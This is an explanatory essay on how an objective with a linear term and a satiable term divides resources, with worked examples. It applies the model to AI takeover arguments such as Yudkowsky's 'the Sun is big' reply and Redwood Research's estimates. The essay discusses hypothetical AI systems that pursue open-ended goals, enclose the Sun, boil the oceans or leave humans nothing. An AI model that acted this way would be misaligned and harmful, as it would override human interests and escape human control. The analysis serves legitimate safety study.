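# How an objective with one linear and one satiable term divides resources

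## The question and the concepts it needs

Some agents want one thing without limit and another only up to a point. A household may want just enough food but as much money in the bank as it can get, and any money it spends on food can't be saved. If such an agent divides its resources as well as it can by its own standards, will it put enough toward the limited want to satisfy it fully, only enough to satisfy it partly, or nothing at all?

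A modest want takes few resources to satisfy, which suggests that a rich agent will satisfy it almost as an afterthought. But an agent with an unlimited want can always use one more unit, which suggests that it will leave nothing over. People who argue about whether a very powerful AI would leave Earth alone rely on both intuitions. Some say that space is so large that such an AI would have no need of Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky answers, in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, that giving up even a little sunlight would leave such an AI with less of something it can use, so no resource is spare. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.) Others argue over whether an AI that cared only slightly about humans would spare them. Neither intuition is much use until it is quantified,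 which requires a formula.

### The standard objective

The simplest formula with both wants in it is a sum of two terms:

U = A·v(x) + B·y, with x + y = R

A woman has R = 100 coins. She wants a few meals and otherwise values every coin equally, so she spends x coins on meals and keeps y. The score v(x) measures how well fed x coins make her, from 0 (nothing to eat) to 1 (she wants no more). A is the weight on that score, and B is the value of each coin she keeps. Her objective is U = A·v(x) + B·y, and the optimum is the division of coins that makes U largest.

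Let a meal cost 5 coins, and let A = 40 and B = 1. Her meals might then look like this:

| Meals | Coins spent, x | How well fed, v(x) | Value of eating, A·v(x) | Added by the last meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.80 | 32 | 12 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.95 | 38 | 6 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.00 | 40 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.00 | 40 | 0 |

If she buys two meals, eating contributes 32, the 90 coins she keeps contribute 90, and U is 122.

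U only ranks the possible divisions. If A and B both double, U doubles for every division and the ranking stays the same, so only the ratio of A to B matters. Even that ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of v and the unit of y. If her savings are counted in half-coins, B falls to one half, although nothing about her has changed. Saying that an agent has "a weight of one in a million" on some goal therefore means little unless one also says what that is a millionth of.

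### Linear, concave and bounded terms

B·y is the linear term, so each further coin adds the same value B, however many coins she already has. Some moral theories are also linear. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) gives the example of hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total happiness. On this view, one more happy mind adds as much value to a population of 10 billion as to a population of 10.

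A·v(x) is the concave term, in which each further unit adds no more than the one before. The textbook section *12.7 Mathematical Cleanup* has the formal definition. Take any two amounts p and q and any fraction a between 0 and 1. Then v is concave if

v(a·p + (1 − a)·q) ≥ a·v(p) + (1 − a)·v(q)

In words, the value of an amount between two others is at least as high as the corresponding weighted average of their values. For example, 10 coins is halfway between 0 and 20 and makes the woman 0.80 fed, while the average of the scores for 0 and 20 coins is only 0.50. A straight line also meets this condition (the two sides are equal), as does a line that climbs steadily and then goes flat.

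A concave term can grow without limit. CORE Econ's *Leibniz 5.4.1*, a short mathematical supplement to an economics textbook, uses the function b·t^α as its example, where t is hours of free time, b is positive and α lies between 0 and 1. With α = ½, each time free time quadruples, its value doubles. A day has only 24 hours, but the formula has no ceiling. A bounded term is a concave term with a ceiling, a value it cannot exceed however much it receives.

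Some bounded terms reach their ceiling at a certain amount, called the satiation level, S. The woman's satiation level is 20 coins, because a fifth meal adds nothing. Other bounded terms approach their ceiling but never reach it. If her score were x/(x + 10), 10 coins would bring her to 0.5, 90 coins to 0.9 and 990 coins to 0.99, but no number of coins would bring her to 1. Such a term has a ceiling but no satiation level. In ordinary use, Bostrom's word for goals that limited resources can satisfy, "resource-satiable", covers both kinds of term, but they differ in the calculation because only the first kind has a point at which it stops gaining.

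### What a unit is worth, and what it costs

The marginal value of a resource in some use is the value added by one more small unit of it. This is always B for the linear term, but for the concave term it depends on how much that term has already received. The woman's first meal costs 5 coins and adds 20, or 4 per coin, while her fourth costs the same and adds only 2, or 0.4 per coin. Where v is a smooth curve, the concave term's marginal value is A times the slope of v, A·v′(x).

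The opportunity cost is what the linear term loses when a unit of resource, or a whole object, goes to the concave term. Each of her meals has an opportunity cost of 5, because the 5 coins would have added 5 had she kept them. MIRI's essay gives a larger example, in which an AI surrounds the Sun with energy collectors and must decide whether to leave a hole so that light still reaches Earth. Leaving the hole means "a little less income" for everything else the AI wants to do, and that lost income is the opportunity cost.

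At the optimum the concave term can end up in one of three conditions. It may receive its satiation level. It may receive something, but less than that, in which case it is "short". Or it may receive nothing, in which case it is "crowded out". Economists call this last outcome a corner solution, because the best choice lies at the very end of the range; a microeconomics textbook from Macmillan explains that it can arise when a good's marginal utility is too low for its relative price. (A corner can also lie at the other end, where the woman spends everything on food and keeps no coins.)

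A concave term that is "short" may be slightly or far below full satisfaction. With three meals out of four, the woman is short but still 95 per cent fed. If a term is bounded but has no satiation level, no finite amount satisfies it completely, so the analyst has to choose a standard for "short", such as 99 per cent of the ceiling.

### Why it matters that the terms add

Because U is a sum, a gain in one term can always make up for a loss in the other, at a fixed rate. Taking away the woman's second meal lowers U by 12, and 12 extra coins restore it, whether she had 10 coins or 10,000. The number of coins a meal is worth to her depends on how many meals she has (the first is worth 20), but not on how many coins she has.

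Economists call an objective of this form quasilinear utility. CORE Econ introduces it with Angela, a farmer who values free time and grain. Her utility is U(t, c) = v(t) + c, where t is her free time, c is her grain and v is increasing and concave. She would give up v′(t) bushels of grain for another hour off, an amount that depends only on her free time. Because c is a number of bushels, her utility is also measured in bushels, and t hours of free time are worth v(t) bushels to her. Similarly, dividing the standard objective by B expresses the value of the concave term in units of the linear good, so being fully fed is worth A/B = 40 coins to the woman in the example.

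*12.7 Mathematical Cleanup* writes the same form as u(x, y) = y + v(x) and explains "quasilinear" as "additively separable". That explanation is too broad, because a quasilinear objective must also have a linear term. A sum of two concave terms is additively separable too, but it behaves differently because both marginal values fall as resources increase.

CORE Econ calls the form a restrictive assumption, and the example of the woman with the coins shows why. The formula values being fully fed only 40 more than starving, so it implies that she would give up all her food for 41 extra coins. Hardly anyone would do that, so either A is far larger than 40, or v falls steeply as food runs out, or a sum is the wrong description of what she wants. If an objective really is a sum, a large enough gain in the linear term can make up for any loss in the concave term, including the complete loss of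 what that term values.

The form also appears in discussions of how people might one day divide the resources of space. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses it to argue that the timing of a bargain matters. People with quasilinear utility might get most of what they want from a bargain struck now, because they still lack the goods whose value to them diminishes quickly. Once they are very rich, they will already have those goods and will want only more of what they value linearly, which is harder for a bargain to satisfy.

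### The questions an analyst has to answer

What happens to the concave term in a particular case depends on the answers to six questions. The first three fill in the formula for a resource that the agent can split freely, the next two deal with cases where the resource or its cost is less simple, and the last is about the formula itself.

1. What is the price of a unit? In the formula, a coin that goes to meals is exactly one coin fewer in the bank. Real resources may come in lumps, or may be worth more in one place than in another. The price is always the difference between the best the linear term could do with the resource and the best it could do without it, and this can be much less than the resource's apparent value if there is a cheap replacement.

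2. What shape has the concave term? It may have a satiation level, a ceiling that it never reaches, or no ceiling at all. The kind of want does not settle this. Forethought holds that self-interested wants typically level off fast and altruistic ones slowly or not at all, but it also points out that somebody might value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies for the sake of owning them. Behaviour is a poor guide too. By Forethought's estimate the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which at a 5 per cent return yields $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, some 6 per cent of that yield. Forethought takes this as a weak sign that more wealth would not greatly raise the share that goes to altruism. The figure fits a selfish want that never levels off, but it fits a very small weight on altruism just as well.

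3. How are the weights set? With a fixed weight, A and B stay the same when the total R changes, so a coin is worth 1 to the woman whether she owns a hundred or a million. With a relative weight, the linear term counts the share of the total that it receives, and B = b/R for some constant b. Let b be 100. A coin is then worth 1 when she has 100 coins and 0.01 when she has 10,000. The two versions agree at one level of wealth and at no other.

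4. Is the resource replaceable? One coin is as good as another, but the woman may want to eat at the table her grandfather built, and a dealer may offer her 30 coins for the wood. The table is a non-fungible resource, a particular thing for which at least one of the terms accepts no substitute. She cannot give the concave term a few per cent of it and keep the rest, so she has to compare the two whole outcomes. Earth is the case that people argue about.

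5. Does the cost grow with the total? The price of a meal in coins is the same for a rich buyer as for a poor one. An hour at the stove is different: it costs 10 coins to someone who earns 10 coins an hour, and 10,000 to someone who earns 10,000. Any sacrifice that delays the agent's whole project, or puts the whole of it at risk, has a cost of this second type, and the agent's wealth does not make it easier to bear.

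6. Is the objective really a sum? Bostrom's paper has an instructive counterexample. He proposes giving an AI a possibly unbounded goal U₁ together with a bounded one, U₂, which runs from 0 to 1, and where U₁ is not negative he combines them as U = U₁(1 + γU₂) + εU₂. The constant γ sets the importance of the bounded goal, and ε is tiny. The main part of this is a product. With γ = 0.1, satisfying U₂ completely is worth about 10 when U₁ stands at 100, and about 10 million when U₁ stands at 100 million. In the standard objective with fixed weights it would be worth the same A in both cases. An analyst who finds a product where the first five answers assumed a sum has to go back and work out the weights again.

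## Dividing one shared resource

The woman with 100 coins can decide how many meals to buy by considering one meal at a time. She buys a meal if it adds more to U than the 5 coins it costs. The first three meals do, but the fourth would add only 2, so she stops at three. Three meals give her U = 38 + 85 = 123, compared with 122 for two meals and 120 for four.

Because v is concave, she can stop at the first meal that isn't worth its price. If the fourth isn't worth it, the fifth won't be either. If v weren't concave and the fifth meal added 30, stopping after three would be a mistake, and she would have to compare whole bundles of meals instead.

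### The rule

The same test works for a resource that the agent can split as finely as it likes. Whatever doesn't go to the concave term goes to the linear term, so y = R − x, and the objective becomes

U = B·R + [A·v(x) − B·x]

B·R is the value the agent would get if it gave all its resources to the linear term. The bracket is the net gain from diverting x units to the concave term, which is the value they add there minus the value the linear term loses. B·R doesn't depend on how the agent divides its resources, so the agent only needs to maximize the bracket.

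One more small unit for the concave term changes the bracket by A·v′(x) − B per unit. This is positive as long as the concave term's marginal value exceeds B, and because v is concave it can only fall as x rises. The rule is therefore to give units to the concave term while A·v′(x) is greater than B, and then to give everything else to the linear term. If v is a smooth curve, the switch comes at the amount x* where

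A·v′(x*) = B

Three things can happen.

1. If A·v′(0) is at most B, even the first unit is worth no more in the concave term than in the linear one. The concave term gets nothing.
2. If A·v′(0) is greater than B and R is at least x*, the concave term gets x* and the linear term gets R − x*.
3. If A·v′(0) is greater than B but R is smaller than x*, the agent runs out before it reaches the switch. The concave term gets the whole budget.

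In the second and third cases, the concave term gets the resource first and the linear term gets only the remainder, because the first units add more value through the concave term. This happens without any separate rule giving the concave term priority. An agent that has little of the resource therefore allocates none of it to the linear term.

The satiable term can receive x* and still fall short of satiation. If v levels off smoothly, its slope just below the satiation level S is close to zero, while B is not, so the agent stops short of S. The size of the shortfall depends on the shape of v. If v rises steeply all the way to S and then abruptly becomes flat, the term can receive all of S.

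### A worked example

Take v(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k), a bounded term with a ceiling of 1 and no satiation level. The constant k sets how much it takes to fill: the first k units bring it to 63 per cent of the ceiling, and each further k units close 63 per cent of the gap that is left. Let A = 100, k = 10 and B = 1. The marginal value of the concave term is then

A·v′(x) = (A/k)·e^(−x/k) = 10·e^(−x/10)

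The satiable term's marginal value starts at 10 per unit, ten times that of the linear term. It falls to 1 at x* = 10·ln 10, or about 23 units, where v is 0.90. The agent leaves the last 10 per cent unfilled because further units are worth more to the linear term. Closing half of that gap would take another 6.9 units, worth 6.9 to the linear term, and add only 5 to the satiable term.

The total R has not come into the calculation so far. It matters only for whether there are 23 units to give:

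| Total R | To the concave term | To the linear term | Share to the concave term | Concave term, as a share of its ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 86% |
| 100 | 23 | 77 | 23% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 23 | 999,977 | 0.0023% | 90% |

The agent has ten thousand times as much of the resource in the third row as in the second, but the concave term gets the same amount. With fixed weights, once R exceeds x*, a larger R reduces the concave term's share but doesn't change the amount it gets.

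Shares are therefore poor evidence of what such an agent cares about. A, k and B are the same in the first and third rows, yet someone who saw only the first might conclude that the agent had no unlimited want, and someone who saw only the third might conclude that it had lost its limited one.

The amount the concave term gets depends on B, the linear term's return per unit of resource. For this v, the concave term reaches a fraction 1 − k·B/A of its ceiling at the optimum, as long as that fraction is positive and the budget is large enough. Raising B to 2 cuts its allocation to 16 units and its value to 80 per cent of the ceiling. At B = 5 it gets 7 units and reaches 50 per cent, and at B = 10 it gets nothing, however large R is.

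Whether a concave term gets anything depends on its initial slope, A/k in this example, not on the value of satisfying it in full. In the last result, filling the term completely would still be worth 100, but giving it 10 units would add only 63 while taking 100 from the linear term. Giving it 1 unit would add about 9.5 and take away 10. A concave term with the same A = 100 that fills ten times more slowly (k = 100) gets nothing even at B = 1.

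Higher productivity also affects the division differently from greater wealth. Suppose a new technology lets the linear term get twice as much out of every unit. B rises from 1 to 2, and the concave term's allocation drops from 23 units to 16. If the technology also doubles what the concave term gets out of a unit, k falls from 10 to 5, and 11.5 units bring it to the same 90 per cent as before. Progress that helps both uses equally therefore leaves the concave term as well satisfied as it was, with half the resources, but it can be crowded out if only the linear use improves.

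### "The Solar System is large"

These results are enough to judge the argument that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. It is common among effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, answers with an analogy. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, has $170 billion, but it doesn't follow that he will give you $77. (Yudkowsky chose the sum so that its ratio to Arnault's fortune matches the ratio of the sunlight Earth receives to the Sun's whole output.)

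In the standard objective, Arnault's interest in your having $77 is a concave term with A = 0. Its marginal value is zero from the first dollar on, and a dollar is worth something to him elsewhere, so you get nothing. A larger fortune wouldn't change this, because R doesn't appear in the comparison. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he grants that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to". He says that wanting to matters far more than having $170 billion. Yudkowsky himself has far less money and could still buy a $77 Lego set.

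The argument from size fails for this reason. A large total helps a concave term only by ensuring that the budget doesn't run out before x*. It can turn the third outcome into the second, but it can't change the first. And if the AI did want humans to live, it would hardly need a large total. Yudkowsky points out that human bodies could run on a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth alone, so he asks why anyone who expects the AI to care would need the Solar System to be large.

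Yudkowsky's reply doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would spare Earth, and he doesn't claim that it does. He is answering people who rely on size alone and who reject the idea that an AI could be made to care about humans, so his analogy assumes that the AI has no such preference. He has other reasons for believing this, but someone who thinks an AI might come to care a little about humans can accept everything he says about Arnault.

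A small weight on the concave term also has to meet this condition. In the worked example, with k = 10 and B = 1, the concave term gets nothing if A is 10 or less. At A = 11 it gets about 1 unit and reaches 9 per cent of its ceiling, and at A = 20 it gets 7 units and reaches 50 per cent. Whether the term gets anything depends on how A compares with B, so it can't be settled by "it has plenty", which leaves out A, or by "it cares a little", which leaves out B.

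Describing the resources needed as a share of the total can be just as misleading. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. With fixed weights, even a share that small can add more to the linear term than the whole concave term is worth. If the AI has a trillion units and B = 1, a billionth of them is 1,000 units, which would add 1,000 to the linear term. A concave term with a ceiling of 100 can't justify giving up that much. The result is different if the AI's concern for humans amounts to a willingness to give up a certain fraction of whatever it has, because then the weights themselves change with R.

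Redwood Research also distinguishes several things that an AI with a slight preference for human survival might spend resources on. Scanning people's brains and keeping them alive as software takes the least, keeping their bodies alive in shelters takes more, and preserving Earth takes more still. An AI with a very small motivation might stop at the shelters while its industry boils the oceans outside. When an agent can satisfy a concave term in stages, the rule applies to each stage separately, so each must be worth the extra resources it takes, however little the previous one took. Whether an AI "cares enough to spare humans" therefore depends on which of these outcomes is meant.

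### Getting something in return

An agent with A = 0 might still leave resources with somebody else if it gets something back. The standard objective has no separate term for this. If a unit held by humans earns the agent more than B, leaving it with them serves the linear term, even without any concern for humans.

Some people expect trade to protect humans in this way because of Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. Yudkowsky gives an example with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is better than Sylvania at making both, but both countries gain from trade. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and buys half its hot dogs from Sylvania, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45.

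The example compares trade with no trade, and in both cases Sylvania keeps its land and its workers. The agent in the standard objective can also take the land and use it itself. Trade is better for the agent only if the land produces more of what the agent values when Sylvania uses it than when the agent does. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if humans could do more with Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence could, by the superintelligence's own standards. He also notes that even a buyer who badly wants your cookie won't pay $77 for it if he can get one for less elsewhere. Again, the buyer's wealth makes no difference. The law of comparative advantage is true, but it doesn't determine whether a unit left with humans earns more than B.

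### Several limited wants at once

Most agents have more than one limited want. With n of them the objective is

U = A₁·v₁(x₁) + … + Aₙ·vₙ(xₙ) + B·y

where the x's and y add up to R. One might expect the limited wants to compete with each other, so that a slight concern for humans loses out to a stronger concern for something else. As long as the linear term gets anything at all, they don't. The next best use of any unit is then the linear term, at a price of B, so every want faces the same test that it would face alone: it gets units until Aᵢ·vᵢ′(xᵢ) falls to B, and none if it starts at or below B.

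Suppose three wants have the same exponential shape, with k = 10, and weights of 100, 20 and 5. Their first units are worth 10, 2 and 0.5 respectively.

| | Linear term with B = 1, R = 100 | Linear term with B = 1, R = 20 | No linear term, R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want with A = 100 | 23.0 | 18.0 | 48.7 |
| Want with A = 20 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 32.6 |
| Want with A = 5 | 0 | 0 | 18.7 |
| Linear term | 70.0 | 0 | – |
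| Value of one more unit of R | 1 | 1.65 | 0.08 |

In the first column, the strongest want gets 23 units, the same as when it was the only want. Removing it wouldn't help the other two, because all 23 units would go to the linear term. The weakest want gets nothing, and would still get nothing without the two stronger ones, because its marginal value starts at 0.5, below the linear term's marginal value of 1.

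In the second column, the separate demands add up to more than the budget. The demands of the first two wants total 30 units, but only 20 are available. The linear term gets nothing, and the price rises to 1.65, where the wants' demands add up to exactly 20. The want with A = 20 loses more than two thirds of its previous allocation.

In the third column the wants still compete, but there is no linear term, so the marginal value of resources falls as the agent gets more of them. At R = 100 it is down to 0.08, and even the weakest want gets 19 units and reaches 85 per cent of its ceiling. More resources would bring it closer to 100 per cent. The argument that the Solar System is large therefore works for one type of agent, one that cares at least slightly about humans and whose other wants all level off, because a surplus is worth almost nothing to it. Adding one linear term with B = 1 reduces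 the weakest want's share to zero, whatever the total.

Enough small wants can also exhaust a large budget. Yudkowsky imagines Arnault spending $77 each on random things until his money is gone. He could buy fewer than three billion of them, and there are many more possible things than that to spend $77 on. Anyone who argues that an AI could easily satisfy one small want should therefore ask how many other wants of the same size it has.

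### One open-ended want is enough to keep acquiring

Yudkowsky thinks an AI would probably have a linear term. Gradient descent, the method of small automatic adjustments that produces today's AI systems, might give an AI a messy set of goals with, in his phrase, "a hundred pieces". He argues that a goal about the whole world is simpler than one with an extra mechanism that confines it to a certain region, time or amount of effort, so at least one of the hundred would probably be open-ended. The AI could then always do slightly better by using a little more energy, which he thinks is enough to make it want to enclose the whole Sun in energy collectors.

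Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make the same argument in *Can the AI be satisfied*, on the book's website. They consider a person who wants enough oxygen and also wants to make the world better. Only the first want has a limit, so the two together have none. Likewise, an AI might satisfy most of its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant, but a single goal not yet perfectly satisfied would give it a use for the rest of the universe.

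The standard objective supports this as a claim about how much the AI would try to acquire. Because the sum includes a linear term, another unit of R is always worth at least B, even when the other ninety-nine wants are satisfied. The objective doesn't show how likely it is that one goal in a hundred is open-ended. That depends on what training produces, and an argument from simplicity is fairly weak evidence about that.

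But how much an agent acquires and how it divides what it has are different questions. The person in the example doesn't breathe any less because she wants to improve the world. Her want for oxygen is steep at first and she satisfies it completely, and the open-ended want gets the rest. If Anyone Builds It in fact describes the AI as spending "the universe's remaining resources" on its unsatisfied goal, and "remaining" is the right word. If one of the other ninety-nine pieces were a concern for humans, the open-ended piece would explain why the AI took the Sun, but not whether the humans got their x*. That would still depend on whether their first units were worth more than B. (It matters a great deal here that humans already live on some of the matter the AI would be taking, so that what they need may not be a few units out of a common pool.)

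An open-ended want doesn't have to be linear either. Suppose the hundredth piece is worth 2√y. It always gains from more resources, so the AI never stops acquiring them, but a further unit is worth only 1/√y, which is 0.1 when y = 100 and 0.001 when y = 1,000,000. If this AI has a million units to divide, the want with A = 5, which gets nothing next to a linear term with B = 1, gets 62 units and reaches 99.8 per cent of its ceiling. Knowing that some want always gains from more resources is therefore enough to predict that an AI will take everything it can reach, but predicting that it will leave nothing for a weaker want requires knowing that the value of further units stays high.

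### A split that no single sum recommends

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss a division that looks like a result of this rule but has a different source. They argue that digital minds capable of good and bad lives could be "super-beneficiaries", far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. Such minds might need less energy, run thousands of times faster and feel pleasures that human brains can't produce. In one hypothetical case, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month keeps ten digital minds alive for a year.

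If a month of any life counts the same, that energy supports 120 months of life in the second use and 1 in the first. This is the lopsided progress described above, in which B rises and the concave term gains nothing. Shulman and Bostrom accept that this corner solution follows from a simple utilitarian view. Under that view, everything would go to the super-beneficiaries and humanity would be left to die out, unless humans were still useful for something.

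"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" compares three policies. The first gives all resources to humans, the second gives them all to digital super-beneficiaries, and the third gives 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. By a total utilitarian standard, the third policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. By an ordinary human standard, it may be more than 90 per cent as good as the first, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger that even 0.01 per cent of it would make humans very wealthy.

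This policy is a compromise between two evaluations, not the optimum of one sum. It ranks second by both the utilitarian and the human standard. Shulman and Bostrom recommend it because it does well by both, and because people who don't know which side will prevail can agree to make the two extremes less likely. Possible motives they give include hedging against moral error, respecting the fact that people hold different moral views, allowing for bargaining, and being realistic about power.

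A weighted sum of the two scores can produce the same split. Suppose that human satisfaction has the exponential shape used above and reaches 90 per cent at a share of 0.01 per cent, and that the digital minds' score is their share of the total. Then 0.01 per cent is the optimal human share if the human score has about 1/2,300 of the weight of the digital minds' score. With equal weights the optimal human share would be 0.044 per cent, and with a relative human weight below about 1/23,000 it would be zero. The paper doesn't propose any of these weights, and the case for the compromise doesn't depend on them, so the 0.01 per cent share isn't evidence of how much anyone values humans.

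Combining the two standards is hard for the same reason. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone unsure whether creating new happy beings is good could reach opposite conclusions, depending on how she handles her uncertainty. Under one method, she should spend everything on super-beneficiaries even if she thinks this is probably a mistake. Under another, which they find more plausible, she should set something aside for existing humans even if she thinks it would probably be better not to. One would expect the first result from a sum in which a very large B outweighs its low probability.

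The split fixes a share, so the human amount doubles whenever the total doubles, whereas under the rule with fixed weights the amount stays at x* and the share shrinks. Abundance therefore helps people under the split, provided they can be sure of keeping their share. Shulman and Bostrom regard describing a good division as easier than preventing one side from trampling on the other afterwards. If the digital minds ended up in control and judged by the utilitarian sum alone, they would gain by taking back the last 0.01 per cent, and the agreement would depend on some outside force to stop them. One remedy Shulman and Bostrom suggest is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement, which in effect adds a concave term for humans to the objective of whoever does the dividing. They think this could be defensible, but they also ask whether it is acceptable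 to engineer a mind so that it will consent.

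## How the shape of the concave term changes the answer

Whether a limited want is fully satisfied depends on how much its last units add per coin compared with a banked coin. The woman with 100 coins stops one meal short of being fully fed because the fourth meal adds 0.4 per coin and a banked coin is worth 1 to her. If a banked coin were worth only 0.3, she would buy the fourth meal too.

### The last unit before satiation

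Suppose the concave term has a satiation level S and the agent owns at least S units. The term gets all of S exactly when

A·v′(S⁻) ≥ B

where v′(S⁻) is the slope of v just below S. Because v is concave, the last unit below S is the least valuable of all the units that do any good. If that one is worth at least B, so are all the earlier ones. If it isn't, the agent stops before reaching it. (When the two sides are equal, S is still a best choice, though perhaps not the only one.)

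Beyond S the slope is zero, so the condition requires the slope to drop from at least B/A to zero at the single point S, which gives the graph a kink. For example, a host who needs one chair for each of ten guests benefits as much from the tenth chair as from the first, and not at all from an eleventh.

Heating a room is different because a tenth of a degree below the perfect temperature is hardly worse than the perfect temperature itself. Someone who pays for heating will therefore leave the room very slightly too cold as long as fuel costs anything at all. With any curve that flattens smoothly, the best allocation likewise stops short of the satiation point, however small B is.

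### Five shapes compared

The shortfall varies greatly with the shape of the concave term. In the table below, A = 100, S = 10 and k = 10. The agent has more than 2,500 units to divide, so it never runs out.

| Shape | v(x) | Marginal value at zero | Units received at B = 1 | Units received at B = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped line | min(x/10, 1) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Quadratic | 1 − (1 − x/10)² up to x = 10, then 1 | 20 | 9.5 | 2.5 |
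| Exponential | 1 − e^(−x/10) | 10 | 23 | 0 |
| Logarithm | ln(1 + x/10) | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Square root | √x | infinite | 2,500 | 11.1 |

The quadratic row comes out as follows. The slope of v is (2/10)·(1 − x/10), so with A = 100 the marginal value is

A·v′(x) = 20·(1 − x/10)

The marginal value of v starts at 20 and falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 10. Setting it equal to B gives 1 − x/10 = B/20, or x* = 10 − B/2. The term therefore gets 9.5 units at B = 1, 2.5 units at B = 15, and zero once B reaches 20. With these amounts, v reaches 99.75 per cent of its maximum at B = 1 and 44 per cent at B = 15. At B = 1 the term is 5 per cent short of the 10 units that would fully satisfy it, but it loses only 0.25 per cent of its maximum value because the last units add the least.

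For the square root, the slope of v is 1/(2√x), so the marginal value is

A·v′(x) = 50/√x

Setting this equal to B gives √x* = 50/B, or x* = 2,500/B². That is 2,500 units at B = 1 and about 11.1 units at B = 15.

As x approaches zero, the concave term's marginal value, 50/√x, grows without bound. The concave term therefore receives some of the resource for any finite B, the linear term's gain per unit. That amount can be tiny, such as one ten-thousandth of a unit at B = 5,000. The result also requires that the resource can be divided into small enough amounts. If it comes only in whole units, the first one adds 100 to the concave term, so an agent with B above 100 gives that term nothing. The infinite slope at zero is a property of the formula, and an analyst who relies on it should check that the real want behaves that way for very small amounts.

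The square root's 2,500 units are also hard to compare with the other results, because A = 100 doesn't mean the same thing in every row. For the first three shapes, it is the value of complete satisfaction. The logarithm and the square root have no ceiling, so for them 100 is the value at the amount where v = 1, which is about 17 units for the logarithm and 1 unit for the square root.

The capped line and the quadratic make a fairer comparison, since both reach a value of 100 at 10 units, an average of 10 per unit. The capped line spreads this value evenly. The quadratic puts more of it in the early units, some of which are worth more than 15, and less in the late ones, some of which are worth less than 1. The same trade-off applies to any concave term with a satiation level, because its units are worth A/S on average and never rise in value, so the first is worth at least A/S and the last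 at most A/S. An analyst who knows A, S and B but not the shape can still conclude that the term gets something if B is below A/S, and that it gets less than S if B is above A/S.

An error in B also affects the two shapes differently. The capped line gets its full 10 units at B = 9.9 and none at B = 10.1, so a small error can reverse the answer near 10 but changes nothing elsewhere. With the quadratic, each increase of 1 in B reduces the term's allocation by half a unit until it reaches zero.

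The exponential and the logarithm start with the same marginal value, 10, and both stop receiving resources at the same B. They differ in how much they receive when B is low, so knowing only that a want has diminishing returns isn't enough to predict its allocation. Cutting B from 1 to 0.1 raises the exponential's allocation from 23 units to 46, the logarithm's from 90 to 990, and the square root's from 2,500 to 250,000.

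### Wants that need a minimum amount

Small amounts of a resource do nothing to satisfy some wants. Suppose a sealed habitat keeps its inhabitants alive if it gets at least 6 units and is useless with fewer. Then v is 0 below 6 units and 1 at 6 or more, and A is again 100.

The basic rule starts by comparing the value of the first unit with B. Here the first unit alone adds nothing, so an agent that judged one unit at a time would never begin. But 6 units together add 100 and give up 6B from the linear term, so the habitat is worth having whenever B is below about 16.7. The agent comes out 94 ahead at B = 1 and 10 ahead at B = 15, where the capped line in the table got nothing.

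The rule fails because v isn't concave. *Mathematical Cleanup* gives three steps for a consumer choosing between two goods: establish that the objective is concave, check its slope at both ends of the budget, then look for a best point in between. If a concave objective's slope at zero isn't positive, its maximum is at zero. For the habitat, the same slope doesn't rule out a better point above zero.

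The best amount x is the candidate with the largest A·v(x) − B·x. The candidates are zero, each threshold, the entire budget, and any point where the marginal value falls from above B to below it. For an indivisible object, such as Earth taken whole, the only candidates are none or all of it.

Considering only the next package can mislead in the same way as considering only the next unit. Suppose 14 more units would turn the habitat into a town and raise its total value from 100 to 400. At B = 18, the first 6 units would add 108 to the linear term, which is more than the habitat's value of 100, so the habitat alone isn't worth building. But all 20 units would add 360 to the linear term, which is less than the town's value of 400, so the town is worth building.

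Often a project needs a fixed amount of resources before it produces any value, and then has ordinary diminishing returns. Suppose the first 6 units build only the habitat's shell, and further units improve life inside along the exponential curve with k = 10. At B = 1, the agent spends 6 units on the shell and 23 on the interior, which adds 90 to the satiable term and gives up 29 in the linear term. At B = 5, the marginal rule would put 7 units into the interior once the shell was built. But the shell and interior together would add 50 and give up about 65, so the agent builds nothing.

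When B rises past about 3.96, the habitat's allocation drops from about 15 units, enough to reach 60 per cent of its ceiling, to nothing. If the shell did not require a fixed 6 units, the allocation would shrink gradually and reach zero only at B = 10. The same happens if the shell is already built and has no other use, because its 6 units then no longer count in the comparison.

A threshold also changes how an agent divides a small budget. Without one, the agent would put the whole budget into the concave term if that term's first units were worth more than B. But an agent with 5 units can't open the original habitat, so it puts all 5 into the linear term. With 6 units and B = 1, it puts everything into the habitat. A larger budget can therefore help satisfy a want by reaching the threshold, but growth beyond that point doesn't help it further.

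Mathematicians handle such cases by replacing the curve with its concave envelope, which *Relative growth rate optimization under behavioral criterion* (2022) defines as the smallest concave function that is nowhere below the original. Like a string pulled tight over the curve, the envelope follows it where it is concave and runs straight across any dip. For the habitat, the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at zero units to 1 at 6 units and is flat from there. This is the capped line with S = 6, so by the kink condition the habitat gets all 6 units if 100/6 is at least B.

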